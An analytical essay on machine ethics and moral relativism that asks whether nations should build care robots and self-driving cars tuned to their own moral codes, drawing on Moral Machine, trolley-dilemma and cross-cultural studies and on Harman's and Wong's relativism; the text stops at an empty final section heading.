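# Ethical relativism and machine ethics: should each nation build machines tuned to its own moral norms?

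## The question and the argument for national machines

Machine ethics is the study of how to make machines behave in ethically acceptable ways. (Computer ethics, the older field, deals mostly with how people use machines.) Anyone building such a machine has to decide whose ethics it will follow. One appealing answer is that each nation needs machines that follow its own moral code, because moral codes differ between nations. A moral code is the set of norms of right and wrong that most members of a group accept and expect one another to follow. National tuning means designing or adjusting a machine to follow the code that people attribute to one nation.

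In a hypothetical case, a care robot on a hospital ward brings patients meals and medicine, talks with them and has access to their records. One patient's biopsy shows a malignant tumour, and her family has asked the staff not to tell her. She asks the robot, "Do I have cancer?"

Suppose most people in country A think a patient should be the first to hear a grave diagnosis. A designer there will probably want the robot to give the family's request no weight against the wishes of a competent adult, and to answer her truthfully or at least tell her that a result has arrived and fetch a doctor. In country B, most people think relatives should receive such news and spare the patient from it, at least for a while. A designer there may want the robot to gently deflect her question and tell the family that she has begun to ask. Some designers in B might accept a flat "no" from the robot, while others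 would not let it lie outright.

Whether a sick woman learns what is wrong with her is a moral question, not just a matter of custom, and the designers in A and B may each think that the other's robot wrongs her. By contrast, whether the robot bows or waves when it enters the room can vary from place to place without any moral principle being at stake.

### Implicit and explicit ethical agents

How a designer would build either answer into the robot depends on the kind of machine. The usual terms come from James Moor, a philosopher at Dartmouth College. *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics* (Moor, 2007) repeats a scheme he had published the year before, which separates four kinds of ethical agent. An ethical impact agent is anything whose actions have ethical consequences, even a watch that gets its owner to appointments on time. An implicit ethical agent has ethical considerations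 built into its design, so the designer has done the ethical thinking in advance. For example, a cash machine pays out the right amount, and a warning device alerts pilots when the ground is near. An explicit ethical agent applies ethical principles itself, identifying the ethically relevant features of a situation and working out which principle should prevail when they conflict. Full ethical agents, such as normal adult humans, also have consciousness, intentionality and free will.

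An implicit care robot might contain a single rule to call the nurse whenever a patient asks about a diagnosis. An explicit one would hold principles about honesty, harm and the patient's right to decide, and would work out what they require in each case. In *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*, a later article for a general audience, Moor recommended that the field aim for explicit agents. Czyszczoń (2025) asks whether the scheme's four categories hold up as a guide to regulation under the European Union's AI Act. Moor acknowledged in 2007 that the difference between implicit and explicit agents may sometimes be only a matter of degree. A present-day language model is hard to classify as either, because it picks up patterns of conduct from examples and can also produce moral reasons on request.

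*Motivations and Risks of Machine Ethics* (Cave, Nyrup and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes between machines that behave in an ethically acceptable way and machines that can reason about ethics. The paper's example is a device that watches patients through a camera, infers their blood sugar and offers insulin once the level reaches a threshold. The factual problem it solves is hard, but the ethical one is trivial. The distinction is useful here because the demand for national tuning concerns behaviour. A care robot that followed one fixed rule in country A and a different fixed rule in country B would satisfy that demand without any moral reasoning.

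In an explicit agent, tuning would go deeper. The best worked example is a program that the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson and the computer scientist Michael Anderson describe in *How Machines Can Advance Ethics* (2009). It learned how to balance prima facie duties, which hold unless a stronger duty overrides them in a given case. The program dealt with one type of dilemma, in which a competent adult refuses a treatment the doctor has recommended, and the doctor must either accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind.

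The choice involves three duties: respecting the patient's autonomy, avoiding harm, and promoting the patient's welfare. Each option is scored on each duty, from −2 for a strong violation to +2 for strong satisfaction. For example, a patient may refuse an antibiotic because of a long-standing religious belief, while understanding the consequences and risking only mild complications. Accepting the refusal then scores +2 on autonomy, −1 on avoiding harm and −1 on welfare, while trying again to persuade the patient scores −1, +1 and +1. The Andersons report that medical ethicists would accept the refusal.

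With these scores, the dilemma has 18 possible profiles. The program derived a principle from the correct verdicts on four of them, and this principle gave the correct verdict on the other 14. It holds that a doctor should challenge a refusal if the refusal is not fully autonomous and accepting it would violate the duty to avoid harm to any degree or severely violate the duty to promote welfare. The Andersons used the principle in EthEl, an eldercare system that determines when to remind a patient about medication and when a refusal is serious enough to notify a supervisor.

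A nation's moral code could enter through the verdicts. The Andersons took theirs from a published discussion by two bioethicists and believed that these verdicts matched a consensus in the field. If they had used four verdicts from ethicists in country B who give a patient's own choice less weight against the judgment of others, the same procedure could have produced a different principle, and EthEl would have behaved differently with patients.

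### Three relativisms and universalism

Whether anyone *should* supply different verdicts for different countries is a philosophical question, and "relativism" covers several answers to it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* (2004, revised June 2026) distinguishes an empirical, a metaethical and a normative position.

Descriptive relativism is the factual claim that groups differ in their basic moral beliefs. For example, one society accepts polygamy and another condemns it. The word "basic" matters because societies can share a value and still act differently when their conditions differ, as the philosopher David Wong (1998) points out in *Descriptive relativism*. Families in A and B may both want to spare the patient suffering and differ only over whether the truth would make her suffer. Wong also reports the relativist reply that such explanations cannot cover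 every disagreement, for example over the moral status of the foetus.

Metaethical relativism is the claim that moral judgments are true or false only relative to a moral code. On this view, "polygamy is wrong" may be true relative to one society's code and false relative to another's, and there is no fact about whether polygamy is wrong independent of any code. In this report, "relativism" without an adjective means this claim.

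Normative relativism is the claim that people ought to tolerate, or defer to, the moral code of another society. For example, a visitor who condemns polygamy ought not to interfere with it where the local code accepts it. Wong's *Moral relativism* (1998) gives a stronger version, in which it is wrong even to pass judgment on the practices of people with a different morality. Most philosophers, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, think that tolerance does not follow from the other two claims, though many people suppose that it does.

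Universalism is the claim that at least some moral judgments hold for everyone, whatever their society accepts. The stock example is that slavery was wrong even in societies that approved of it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* records critics' complaint that a relativist must say that, by the norms of a slave society, slavery is just. Universalism in this sense is fairly modest, because it requires only that some judgments hold for everyone and can leave a great deal to local decision, including perhaps how a family breaks bad news.

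People argued in these terms about a single world standard long before anyone proposed building one into a machine. In 1947, while the United Nations was debating universal human rights, the American Anthropological Association issued a statement that moral values are relative to cultures and that nobody can show one culture's values to be better than another's. The statement was about cultures, and nations came into the debate only because they were the ones voting.

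### How the question entered machine ethics

Relativism entered machine ethics as a worry about computation. Susan Leigh Anderson considered whether ethics could be made computable in her 2005 symposium paper, *Asimov's "Three Laws of Robotics" and Machine Metaethics*. This might seem to require a theory that identifies the right act in every dilemma, and she conceded that experts still disagree about a number of dilemmas. She observed that many people outside the field take this admission as support for relativism, which she described as the view that both sides are correct when people disagree about an action. She noted two versions, one tying ethics to individuals and the other to societies. The Andersons kept this framing in their joint work over the next four years. They described relativism as the view that dilemmas have no single correct answer, and rejected it chiefly because it would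 rule out criticism of what other societies do.

Relativism about societies makes the correct answer to a dilemma depend on the society as well as the case. This is not quite the same as saying that dilemmas have no correct answers, which would leave a machine with nothing to compute. A universalist designer looks for a function that takes the case and returns the right act, and a relativist designer adds the society as an input. The patient's question has an answer once someone specifies country B. The argument for national machines is roughly that relativism, which the Andersons treated as a doubt about the whole enterprise, can serve as a design specification.

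Several writers come close to arguing that each nation should build machines tuned to its own moral norms. Al-Rodhan (2015) did not propose national machines, but in *The Moral Code* he called the question of whose morality robots will inherit the most critical dilemma facing those who would build moral robots, and he noted that values differ across national, religious and ideological boundaries. He expected American morality to remain the default for the time being, because the US military and Silicon Valley were the technology's main backers. He also thought the problem could wait, because artificial moral agents would not have to deal with situations outside the battlefield for the foreseeable future.

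*A/IS culture and context*, a web guide on autonomous and intelligent systems (A/IS), reproduces guidance from *Ethically Aligned Design*, a document of the engineering association IEEE. According to the guidance, people will expect machines that take part in a human community to follow its social and moral norms, and designers should attend to cultural differences while respecting widely held international legal norms. A thoroughgoing relativist would not add the requirement to respect international norms. Robohub's *Teaching robots to behave ethically* starts from the similar idea that if a system of norms structures human culture, robots that enter daily life should have one too.

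Cave and colleagues worry about uniformity for a different reason. Some moral dilemmas may have no resolution because the values in conflict are incommensurable. A person facing such a dilemma still has to act, but one person's choice has a limited effect, whereas a single algorithm can run in many machines at once. If its programmers build in their own way of settling such conflicts, they may spread one group's values everywhere, perhaps without meaning to. Cave and colleagues call this value imperialism and warn that it could erode cultural autonomy. Their argument does not depend on relativism or give nations a special status.

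None of these writers defends national machines on relativist grounds, and nobody else appears to have defended the full argument. People already use each of its premises, though, and quickly combine them in conversation. The version below is therefore a reconstruction, using the fewest premises needed to get from moral differences between nations to a demand for national machines.

### The argument and its form

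1. Nations hold different moral codes.
2. What is right in a society is whatever conforms to that society's moral code.
3. A machine ought to do what is right where it acts.
4. The society that counts is the nation.

Therefore, each nation needs machines tuned to its own moral code.

Premise 1 is descriptive relativism applied to nations. Premise 2 is a form of metaethical relativism. Premise 3 introduces the machine, although the "ought" falls on the people who design and deploy it. Premise 4 specifies which group's norms apply.

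In the care robot case, the codes of A and B differ over whether to tell the patient (premise 1). The relevant society is the nation (premise 4), so telling her is right in A and wrong in B (premise 2). A robot in A therefore ought to tell her, and a robot in B ought not to (premise 3). This conclusion follows if all four premises are true and the codes really do clash over this case.

The premises need separate support, though people often treat premise 2 as if it followed from premise 1. Nations can disagree about what to tell the dying and one of them can still be mistaken. A universalist can accept every anthropological report of moral difference and hold that some codes are wrong on some points. A sceptic can accept the same reports and conclude that nobody knows what is right. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that was the more common response to moral diversity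 among ancient Greek philosophers who doubted that morality is objective. Most arguments for relativism add the claim that reason cannot plausibly be expected to settle every fundamental moral dispute. That claim may be true, but surveys of national attitudes cannot establish it. Premise 2 doesn't depend on premise 1 either. If every nation shared one code, a relativist could still say that the code was what made things right.

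Premise 2 also depends on an unstated choice about whose code applies. Relativists distinguish agent relativism, which applies the standards of the people whose conduct is in question, from appraiser relativism, which applies the standards of the people making the judgment. Suppose a firm in country A sells care robots to a hospital in country B, and its engineers ask whether the robot ought to keep the diagnosis from the patient. If they are appraiser relativists, they judge by A's code, and the answer is no. Appraiser relativism, the more common position, therefore gives the exporter no reason to tune the robot to B. Agent relativism is little more help until someone decides whether a robot belongs to the society that built it or the one whose patients it looks after.

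Premise 2 avoids this by tying rightness to the place where the act happens. That is harmless within a single society, where premise 3 is close to a truism, since a machine ought to do what is right. But it is a substantial assumption for machines that cross borders, and a defender of the argument needs to give a reason for it. Normative relativism would provide one, because it implies that the firm should defer to its customers' code. The argument would then have a fifth premise, which relativism by itself does not imply.

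Premise 4 also needs its own argument. Relativists say that moral truth is relative to some group, but few of them have nations in mind. The philosopher Gilbert Harman holds that judgments about what a person ought to do apply among people who have implicitly entered into an agreement. The philosopher Jesse Prinz holds that they depend on the sentiments of whoever is judging. David Velleman writes of communities that classify the available kinds of action differently. A nation might be a group of Harman's or Velleman's sort, but someone would have to show it, and on Prinz's view two sisters at the same bedside could each be right relative to her own sentiments. The examples that people naturally use when thinking about machines are not national either. The University of Oxford's *Diversity in ethics* asks whether designers will program self-driving cars to drive like the taxi drivers of Rome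 or like a farmer in rural Lincolnshire, examples drawn from a city and a county.

Even if all four premises are true, a robot may not need to act differently under different codes, because two codes can differ widely and still permit some of the same acts. Suppose A's code forbids deceiving the patient and entitles her to a prompt answer from a doctor, while B's code forbids anyone but the family or the doctor to break the news. A robot that replies "Your doctor should talk to you about that, and I'll call her now" complies with both. The reply would violate B's code if that code also forbade any hint that there was something to talk about. So the argument works only for cases in which no single act satisfies both codes, and premise 1 as stated does not guarantee that such cases are common. They may be rare for a robot that mainly lifts patients and delivers trays.

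The largest gap in the argument is between the last premise and the conclusion. The premises support different behaviour in different places, which does not require each nation to have its own machines. One care robot could hold the codes of both A and B and apply whichever fits its location, much as a telephone holds many languages and displays one. An implicit agent would switch between sets of rules, and an explicit agent of the Andersons' kind would switch between principles, each learned from one country's verdicts. A self-driving car that crosses a border would need a similar ability anyway. Defenders of national tuning can accept this without much loss, since adjusting a machine counts as tuning it.

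The premises also don't require a nation to build the machines itself. As far as premises 1 to 4 go, a health ministry in country B that wants its care robots to deflect the patient's question can write that requirement into a contract and buy the robots from a firm in country A. Country B may still prefer to employ its own engineers if it distrusts foreign ones, since, as *The Challenge of Moral Machines* in Philosophy Now observes, the values that go into these systems are largely those of the engineers and designers who build them, or of the companies they work for. But that preference is about trust and control, and a universalist could share it, as she could share other reasons for national tuning that have nothing to do with relativism.

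## How far moral codes differ between nations

The argument for tuning machines to each nation's norms begins with the claim that nations hold different moral codes. Surveys and travellers' reports describe many differences, but only some are differences of moral principle. Others come from customs, from beliefs about facts, or from people applying the same principle in different circumstances.

### Four kinds of apparent difference

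Differences in custom are the easiest to set aside. Staff in one hospital call patients by title and surname, and staff in another use first names. Both groups mean to show respect, and neither needs to think the other wrongs its patients. A nurse who used first names in the more formal hospital might well insult someone, but only because people there would take it as disrespect, which both hospitals condemn.

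Moral disagreements that come from different beliefs about facts are harder to spot. James Rachels, in his textbook *The Elements of Moral Philosophy* (1986), imagines a poor society whose members refuse to eat cows because they believe that human souls pass into animals after death, and that a cow might therefore be someone's grandmother. People elsewhere also think it wrong to eat one's grandmother, so the disagreement is about whether her soul could be in a cow. Richard Brandt, in *Ethical Theory* (1959), discusses a harsher case, in which people think it right to kill their parents before old age makes them feeble. They believe that the dead live on in the same physical condition they died in, so a son could see the killing as a kindness.

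An outsider can easily mistake a belief about an act's consequences for a difference of moral principle. Astuti and Bloch (2015), in *The causal cognition of wrong doing*, argue that Malagasy people understand the role of intention well, even in cases of incest, though their beliefs about incest can seem to ignore it. They expect incest to bring catastrophe even when the couple did not know they were related, and they hold the whole community responsible for repairing the damage. But they consider who is to blame separately from the much more troubling question of what incest would mean for society.

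Circumstances can also make people with the same principle act differently. Rachels's example is the Inuit practice of killing some newborn babies. He argues that Inuit parents wanted to protect their children as much as other parents do, but had to make choices that richer families never face. They had barely enough food and moved constantly, and a mother could nurse and carry only so many infants. Parents killed a baby only as a last resort, often after trying to have another family adopt it.

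Brandt looked for a disagreement that no such explanation would cover, and thought he had found one among the Hopi of Arizona, whose ethics he studied in the 1940s. Hopi children caught birds, tied them to strings and played with them so roughly that the birds seldom lived long, and the adults did not object. Brandt asked whether the Hopi believed that birds feel no pain, or that animals are compensated after death. He found no belief that explained their attitude, and concluded that they probably disagreed with most white Americans about how people may treat animals. The philosopher Michele Moody-Adams later objected that outsiders can hardly ever be sure they have ruled out every relevant difference in how people understand an act.

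Only a disagreement of principle, like the one Brandt thought he had found, supports relativism. When two societies differ because of custom, belief or circumstance, a universalist can state a principle that both accept, such as that parents should protect their children, and explain why it leads to different conduct. The universalist cannot explain the difference this way if the societies agree on all the facts of a case and still reach opposite verdicts. Relativism is then one possible explanation, though not the only one.

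Rachels thought that societies disagree on principle less often than they seem to, because no society could survive without certain rules. One of his examples is a general expectation of honesty, without which nobody would have a reason to believe what anyone else said. He allowed that societies may differ over the exceptions to these rules, and the dispute over the care robot is about such an exception.

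### Choices about cars and trolleys

The largest dataset on national moral preferences comes from an online game. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) describes the game, a website launched in June 2016 where visitors decide what a self-driving car should do when it cannot avoid killing someone. Each scenario shows two groups of one to five characters, and visitors click on the outcome they prefer. The scenarios vary nine factors, including the number of characters, their age, sex, fitness and social status, whether they are humans or pets, and whether pedestrians are crossing legally. The researchers collected 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories.

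"The Moral Machine experiment" estimated how much each factor changed a character's chance of survival. Young characters' chance was 49 percentage points higher than old characters', so when a scenario set young against old, visitors to the experiment's website saved the young about three times in four. Worldwide, the strongest preferences were for saving humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old.

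The researchers used an algorithm to group the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents by how similar their preferences were. It produced three clusters. The Western cluster contains North America and many European countries. The Eastern cluster includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. The Southern cluster consists of Latin America, France and some places with French ties. The preferences for saving the young and for saving people of high status were both much weaker in the Eastern cluster and much stronger in the Southern one. Southern countries also had a weaker preference for saving humans over pets, and a notably strong preference for saving women and the physically fit. All three clusters gave about the same weight to whether pedestrians were obeying the law.

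The size of the differences is hard to judge from this comparison because it uses z-scores, which measure how far a cluster lies from the average country in units of the spread between countries. If all countries were nearly alike, a small gap in what people chose could produce a large z-score. The clusters also differ mainly in how strong a preference is, and often not in which side it favours. Suppose, using invented figures, that visitors from one country save the larger group 85% of the time and visitors from another 65%. A car that followed the majority would save the larger group in both countries. The two countries would need different cars only where factors conflict, for example when the car must hit either two old men or one child.

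Some of the variation may come from circumstances. People in poorer countries with weaker institutions were more lenient towards pedestrians who crossed illegally, and Awad and colleagues suggest that they are used to seeing people break rules and go unpunished. Where hardly anyone keeps to the crossings, crossing elsewhere is weak evidence that a person is reckless. Respondents in countries with greater economic inequality also favoured high-status characters more. The researchers suggest that people may absorb the inequality they see every day, or that a society's egalitarian norms may affect both its incomes and its members' answers. *High economic inequality is linked to greater moralization* reports a broader connection between inequality and moral judgment, based partly on a questionnaire that 6,665 people completed at universities in 35 countries.

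Critics of the Moral Machine have objected to its sample and its design. Players chose to take part, and the analysis included countries with as few as 101 of them. Awad and colleagues concede that their respondents may not match the populations of their countries and probably resemble the connected, technically minded people who would buy self-driving cars first. They reply that the results agree with independent evidence. For example, people in countries culturally closer to the United States, as measured by the World Values Survey, tend to play the game more like Americans do (a rank correlation of 0.49). This is decent evidence that the game detects real differences between countries, but weaker evidence of how large those differences are, because keen internet users may be more typical of the population in some countries than in others.

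The game also forces players to choose which group to save. In 2017, a German government commission ruled out any distinction by personal features such as age when a car cannot avoid an accident. A player who agrees with the commission has no option to treat the groups equally. Awad and colleagues point out that players were free to follow a simple rule, such as always letting the car continue straight ahead. But a player has to think of such a rule and apply it throughout. The psychologists Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray objected to the forced choice in *Nature* in 2020, reporting that people tended to prefer equal treatment when they could choose it.

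These preferences would differ from a moral code even if the sample were perfect, because a code also depends on what people expect of one another. Someone may click to save the child and still accept a law that forbids cars to consider age. Awad and colleagues say that policymakers need not follow the public's preference on age, but expect a backlash when a car first sacrifices children.

The same website offered a simpler test in its "classic" mode. In *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020) analysed the answers of 70,000 people to three versions of the trolley problem, with at least 200 respondents from each country. In Switch, a man can divert a runaway trolley from five workers onto a track where it will kill one. In Loop, he can divert it onto a track where one worker's body will stop it before it reaches the five. In Footbridge,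 he can save the five only by pushing a large man in front of the trolley.

Averaged across countries, 81% of respondents accepted the sacrifice in Switch, 72% in Loop and 51% in Footbridge. This order held in all 42 countries, but the level of acceptance varied considerably. Americans were among the most willing to sacrifice one person, and respondents in China and Japan among the least. Earlier studies often compared only these countries and may therefore have exaggerated the gap between East and West, since Asian countries also differ a good deal from one another.

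The researchers connect this variation to relational mobility, which is how easily people in a society can form new relationships. Its correlation with acceptance of the sacrifice was 0.67 in Switch, 0.56 in Loop and 0.64 in Footbridge. They suggest this is because people who endorse the sacrifice seem less trustworthy to others, and a bad impression does more harm where friends are hard to replace. If this is right, some of the difference between nations may be in what people are willing to say, although the researchers think social pressure could also change their beliefs.

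These respondents were volunteers too, and about a third were young, college-educated men. Other studies offer a partial check. In another web-based study, *Sociocultural Influences on Moral Judgments*, Arutyunova, Alexandrov and Hauser (2016) put similar dilemmas to 659 people from Russia, the United States, Britain and Canada. Both the Russian and the Western participants judged harm by action worse than harm by omission, and harm as a means worse than harm as a side effect. *Small-scale utilitarianism* reports that horticulturalists in Nicaragua, who are much further from the usual study population, also readily accept sacrificing one person to save several.

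Even when countries rank the dilemmas in the same order, differences in how many people accept each sacrifice can matter to a designer. Average support for pushing the man in Footbridge is so close to one half that majorities probably favor it in some countries and oppose it in others. A robot that followed national majorities would then push him in some countries and not in others, based on a fairly small difference in opinion. That difference may not last, since acceptance of such sacrifices has risen over the past few decades.

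### Intention, blame and robots

Better evidence for a deep difference comes from research on intention. Whether someone did harm on purpose matters a great deal in American and European law, and to most people there. Barrett, Bolyanatz and colleagues (2016), in *Small-scale societies exhibit fundamental variation in the role of intentions*, tested whether this holds elsewhere. They interviewed 322 people in eight small traditional societies of hunter-gatherers, herders or gardeners and two Western societies, one urban and one rural. Participants heard stories in which someone hit another person, poisoned a well, took a bag or broke a food taboo. In some versions the character acted deliberately or had a motive, and in others the act was an accident or the character had reason to avoid it. Participants then rated how bad the act was, how much punishment it deserved and how it would affect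 the character's reputation.

Across all ten societies together, intentional acts had about five times the odds of being judged one step more harshly on a five-point scale. The effect of intent was largest in the two Western societies, and there was no significant overall effect among the Himba or on Yasawa, in the Pacific. The effect also varied by type of wrong. Intent multiplied the odds by 20 for theft, seven for poisoning and only 1.5 for the food taboo.

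This difference is hard to explain as one of custom, but it may not be purely one of principle either. Yasawa is in a region where researchers have reported norms against speculating about other people's reasons, so some participants may have been unwilling to use information about a character's mind. The Malagasy case also calls for caution, because people who seem to ignore intention may be more worried about something else. *Are some cultures more mind-minded in their moral judgements than others?* adds that people everywhere judge by acts and outcomes alone in some contexts. Societies might therefore share both ways of judging and differ in how widely they use each. Barrett and colleagues also studied communities much smaller than nations, so their results give little support to premise 1 as it stands. But if two nations did differ in this way, the difference would affect a hospital robot's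 decision whether to report a porter who had taken the wrong patient's bag by mistake.

Most of this research is about what people or cars should do. Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz (2021), in *Blaming the Reluctant Robot*, asked about robots and compared Japan with the United States. In their main experiment, participants read about a mine where a repairman or a repair robot could save four miners from a runaway train by opening a chute, but doing so would send a fifth miner to his death. The researchers analysed answers from 712 Japanese and 422 American participants, after excluding people who gave meaningless answers or denied that a robot could be a target of moral judgment.

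| Share who found it permissible to open the chute | Japan | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Human repairman | 39.7% | 56.8% |
| Robot | 50.6% | 54.8% |

Japan and the United States are 17 points apart on what a human may do, but only about four on what a robot may do. A designer who tuned a robot to judgments about humans would conclude that the two countries need different robots. One who used judgments about robots might conclude that a single design would serve both, although a share of 50.6% is too close to half to be a clear majority. This contrast may not be stable. In the researchers' other experiment, where the agent diverted the train with a switch, the gap between new Japanese answers and those from an earlier American study was about nine points for robots and eleven for humans.

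Blame followed a similar pattern in both countries. Participants blamed robots and humans about equally for opening the chute. When the agent did nothing, they blamed the robot more, with an average of 23.7 against 14.3 for the human on a slider from no blame to the most possible. This difference was not statistically significant in the American sample alone. Komatsu and colleagues suggest that people can imagine why a man would hold back from opening the chute and excuse him, but cannot do the same for a robot.

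These gaps are hard to attribute to nationality because the samples also differed in age and occupation. The Japanese participants were students with an average age of 21, while the Americans were online workers with an average age of nearly 37. Participants within each country were also split almost evenly on what the robot may do, which makes it harder to speak of a nation's code.

### Shared values in a different order

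Evidence of agreement comes from anthropologists' descriptions of societies. Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019), in *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, searched descriptions of 60 societies that other scholars had selected to represent the world's main regions. They hold that morality is a set of solutions to problems of cooperation, so they predicted that people everywhere would approve of helping kin, helping one's group, returning favours and injuries, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed goods fairly and respecting property.

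They read 3,460 paragraphs from 603 sources and found 962 instances of one of these behaviours being described as morally good or bad. All but one described it as good. The exception came from the Chuuk of the Pacific, who could admire stealing openly from others as a display of dominance. Seven other paragraphs described the Chuuk as valuing respect for property.

This is strong evidence against the view that moral codes vary without limit, but the method set a low bar for agreement. Coders could count a mere mention of "family loyalty" or "property rights" as approval. The researchers found approval of respecting property in 54 societies and of helping kin in 47, but approval of dividing disputed goods fairly in only nine. They attribute much of this variation to gaps in the records and to their narrow definition of fairness, which is plausible, since societies with more paragraphs in the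 records also tended to show more of the values. In a published comment, the psychologist Paul Bloom objected that morality covers more than cooperation, since people everywhere also care about sex and the treatment of the dead. He doubted that a theory of cooperation could explain the outrage at a man caught having sex with a pig.

The seven values do not include truth-telling. Curry and colleagues found it in their sources but left open whether their theory could explain it. The study therefore does not settle whether all 60 societies value honesty, let alone whether they would want someone to tell a patient that she has cancer.

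A more serious reply is that societies may value the same things but rank them differently. Curry and colleagues accept this, and their theory predicts it, since societies face different problems of cooperation. They could not measure these rankings, but had the impression from their sources that some societies put family before group and others did the reverse. Some societies had an overwhelming duty of revenge, while in others the need to preserve group solidarity came first.

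There is similar evidence of agreement between nations. A supplement by Curry and colleagues cites an older survey of India, Indonesia, Iran, Italy, the United States and Yugoslavia, which found a general consensus on how far people should tolerate various offences and how severely the authorities should punish them. *Different Populations Agree on Which Moral Arguments Underlie Which Opinions* reports that people in the United States, Britain, Israel and Brazil agree on which moral arguments bear on which issues. People who agree that an argument is relevant can still disagree about whether it is decisive.

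The same tendency can lead people in different nations to opposite moral verdicts. *Moral parochialism and contextual contingency across seven societies* reports evidence that adults judge a wrong less severely when it happened long ago or far away, or when local authorities consider it acceptable. If people in two nations both defer to their authorities in this way, they will disagree when their authorities do.

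Agreement about values only partly weakens the case for national machines, because a machine needs guidance mainly when values conflict. Designers in countries A and B could give their robots the same three duties as the Andersons' medical program and still need the robots to rank those duties differently. So premise 1 is defensible if it means nations weigh shared values differently. The evidence that nations hold directly opposed principles is much weaker.

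### Differences that would change what the robot does

None of these studies asked about disclosing a diagnosis. A designer in country B may learn that most people there want the family to hear first. The designer still has to find out why, because the robot's answer to a patient who asks "Do I have cancer?" depends on the reason.

The difference may be one of custom. Doctors in B may always give bad news with the relatives in the room, out of the same concern for the patient that leads doctors in A to speak to her alone. The robot in B should then offer to fetch both the doctor and her family, but it should follow the same rule as a robot in A about whether she may know the news.

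Perhaps people in B believe that patients who learn they have cancer lose hope and die sooner. Doctors can investigate whether that is true. If it is false, a robot that keeps the diagnosis from a patient follows the local norm without serving its purpose. The designer then has a reason to show the hospital the evidence before building the norm into the robot.

The difference may also come from how the hospitals are staffed. Suppose people in both countries think a patient should get such news only when someone is there to answer her questions, but hospitals in B have no doctor on duty at night. At midnight the robot in A calls the doctor, while the robot in B stays with the patient and arranges for a doctor to see her in the morning. Both robots can run the same program, as long as it has access to the staff rota.

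To find out whether A and B still disagree in principle, the designer could ask people in B to imagine that the news would do the patient no harm, that a doctor is at the bedside and that the relatives are ready to support her. If most then say she should be told, they no longer disagree with A. If they still say the decision belongs to the family, they are ranking the family's authority above her wish to know, and a robot that follows their code needs a different principle from the one used in A.

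*Universality and Cultural Diversity in Moral Reasoning and Judgment* also reports that people in collectivist cultures more often justify their judgments by convention, while people in individualist cultures more often appeal to abstract principle. A robot that can explain itself might therefore need to give different reasons for the same action in different cultures.

Even a real difference in ranking may not affect this patient. People in B might let the family's wishes prevail only until she asks directly. In that case, the robots in A and B would differ over whether anyone should raise the subject with her, but they would respond to her question in the same way.

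## Objections to relativism as a basis for machine design

Even if nations weigh shared values differently, a designer still needs a reason to treat each nation's weighting as correct for that nation. Premise 2, that whatever conforms to a society's moral code is right in that society, provides one.

Many people find relativism natural. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes experiments that asked participants whether two people who disagree about a moral question can both be correct. Participants were more likely to answer that only one could be correct when the two people shared a culture than when they came from very different ones. Philosophers have been less sympathetic. Bernard Williams, in *Interlude* (2014), first published in 1972, called relativism "the anthropologist's heresy" and possibly the most absurd view ever put forward in moral philosophy.

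### The relativism that philosophers defend

Premise 2 resembles a view that anthropologists popularized. Ruth Benedict, a student of the anthropologist Franz Boas, wrote in 1934 that morality is a convenient term for socially approved habits. Boas and his students were reacting against scholars who assumed that Western morality was superior. Benedict had a serious argument that people learn what counts as normal from the society that raises them, so those who condemn another society's habits are usually applying their own.

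In *Una defensa del relativismo moral* (2015), the Spanish edition of a 1975 paper, Gilbert Harman complained that critics usually defeat relativism by defining it as an inconsistent view. They take the relativist to believe that there are no universal moral principles, and also that everyone ought to follow the principles of their own group, which would be a universal moral principle. Harman agreed that this version fails, but thought relativists could develop one that withstands philosophical criticism.

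Premise 2 looks a lot like the version he gave up, which is a problem for the case for national machines. In *What Is Moral Relativism?*, Harman (1978) considered a similar principle from Richard Brandt, that an act is wrong for a person in certain circumstances if the principles their society recognises imply that it is wrong in those circumstances. Harman found this implausible and doubted that it was relativism at all, since it seems to apply to everyone. Sepielli, in *How Relativism Got Meta*, likewise describes a relativism that competes with utilitarianism as a theory of what makes acts right. On this view, whether an act is right depends on what people think of it rather than on how much well-being it produces.

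Harman's own test for relativism is whether two people can be subject to different moral demands without some further demand on both of them that explains the difference. Jack ought to drive on the left in England, and Mary ought to drive on the right in France. A universalist can explain this difference, because both ought to drive on the side that law and custom designate. A designer who programs every care robot to follow the code of the society it works in also gives them all a single rule. A robot in one country tells a patient her diagnosis and a robot in another deflects the question because both follow that rule. Premise 2 therefore amounts to a universal principle of conformity, and it needs an argument as any other universal principle does.

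Harman's relativism covers only what he calls inner judgments, such as the judgment that someone ought to have done something or was wrong to do it. He compares them with judgments of size. A dog may be large for a chihuahua but not for dogs in general, and it makes no sense to ask whether it is large without any comparison in mind. In the same way, an act can be wrong in relation to one agreement but not another. People have an agreement in this sense when each intends to follow certain principles on the understanding that the others intend to as well, even if nobody has stated the terms.

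An inner judgment also implies that the person has reasons to act which the speaker endorses. Harman imagines a contented hired killer whose organisation raised him to respect its members and despise everyone else. Harman thinks it would be a misuse of "ought" to say that this man ought not to kill a bank manager, because the moral considerations behind the judgment carry no weight with the killer. People can still call him a criminal and send the police after him.

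Harman's theory fits machines badly. A care robot that follows fixed rules has not entered into any agreement, so the "ought" in premise 3 has to apply to the people who build and run it. Their obligations then depend on the agreements they have joined. An engineer in country A may have no part in the understanding that people in country B share about families and diagnoses. Under Harman's theory, she isn't obliged to honour it merely because her robot will work there.

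David Wong's pluralistic relativism is more useful to a defender of machines tuned to national norms. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Wong thinks that morality serves to promote both cooperation and individual flourishing, and that human nature limits how a morality can do this. For example, most people are somewhat self-interested, so any plausible morality has to include returning good for good. People also develop as effective agents in personal settings such as the family, so a morality cannot demand complete impartiality. These limits leave room for more than one true morality, and the true ones often share values but rank them differently.

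Wong contrasts moralities centred on relationships, which emphasise family and community, with moralities centred on rights, which emphasise individual autonomy. B's practice of telling the relatives first and A's insistence on telling the patient could each belong to a true morality. But Wong does not think a code becomes true just because a society accepts it, so he would reject premise 2 as it stands.

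### A robot for a slave-holding society

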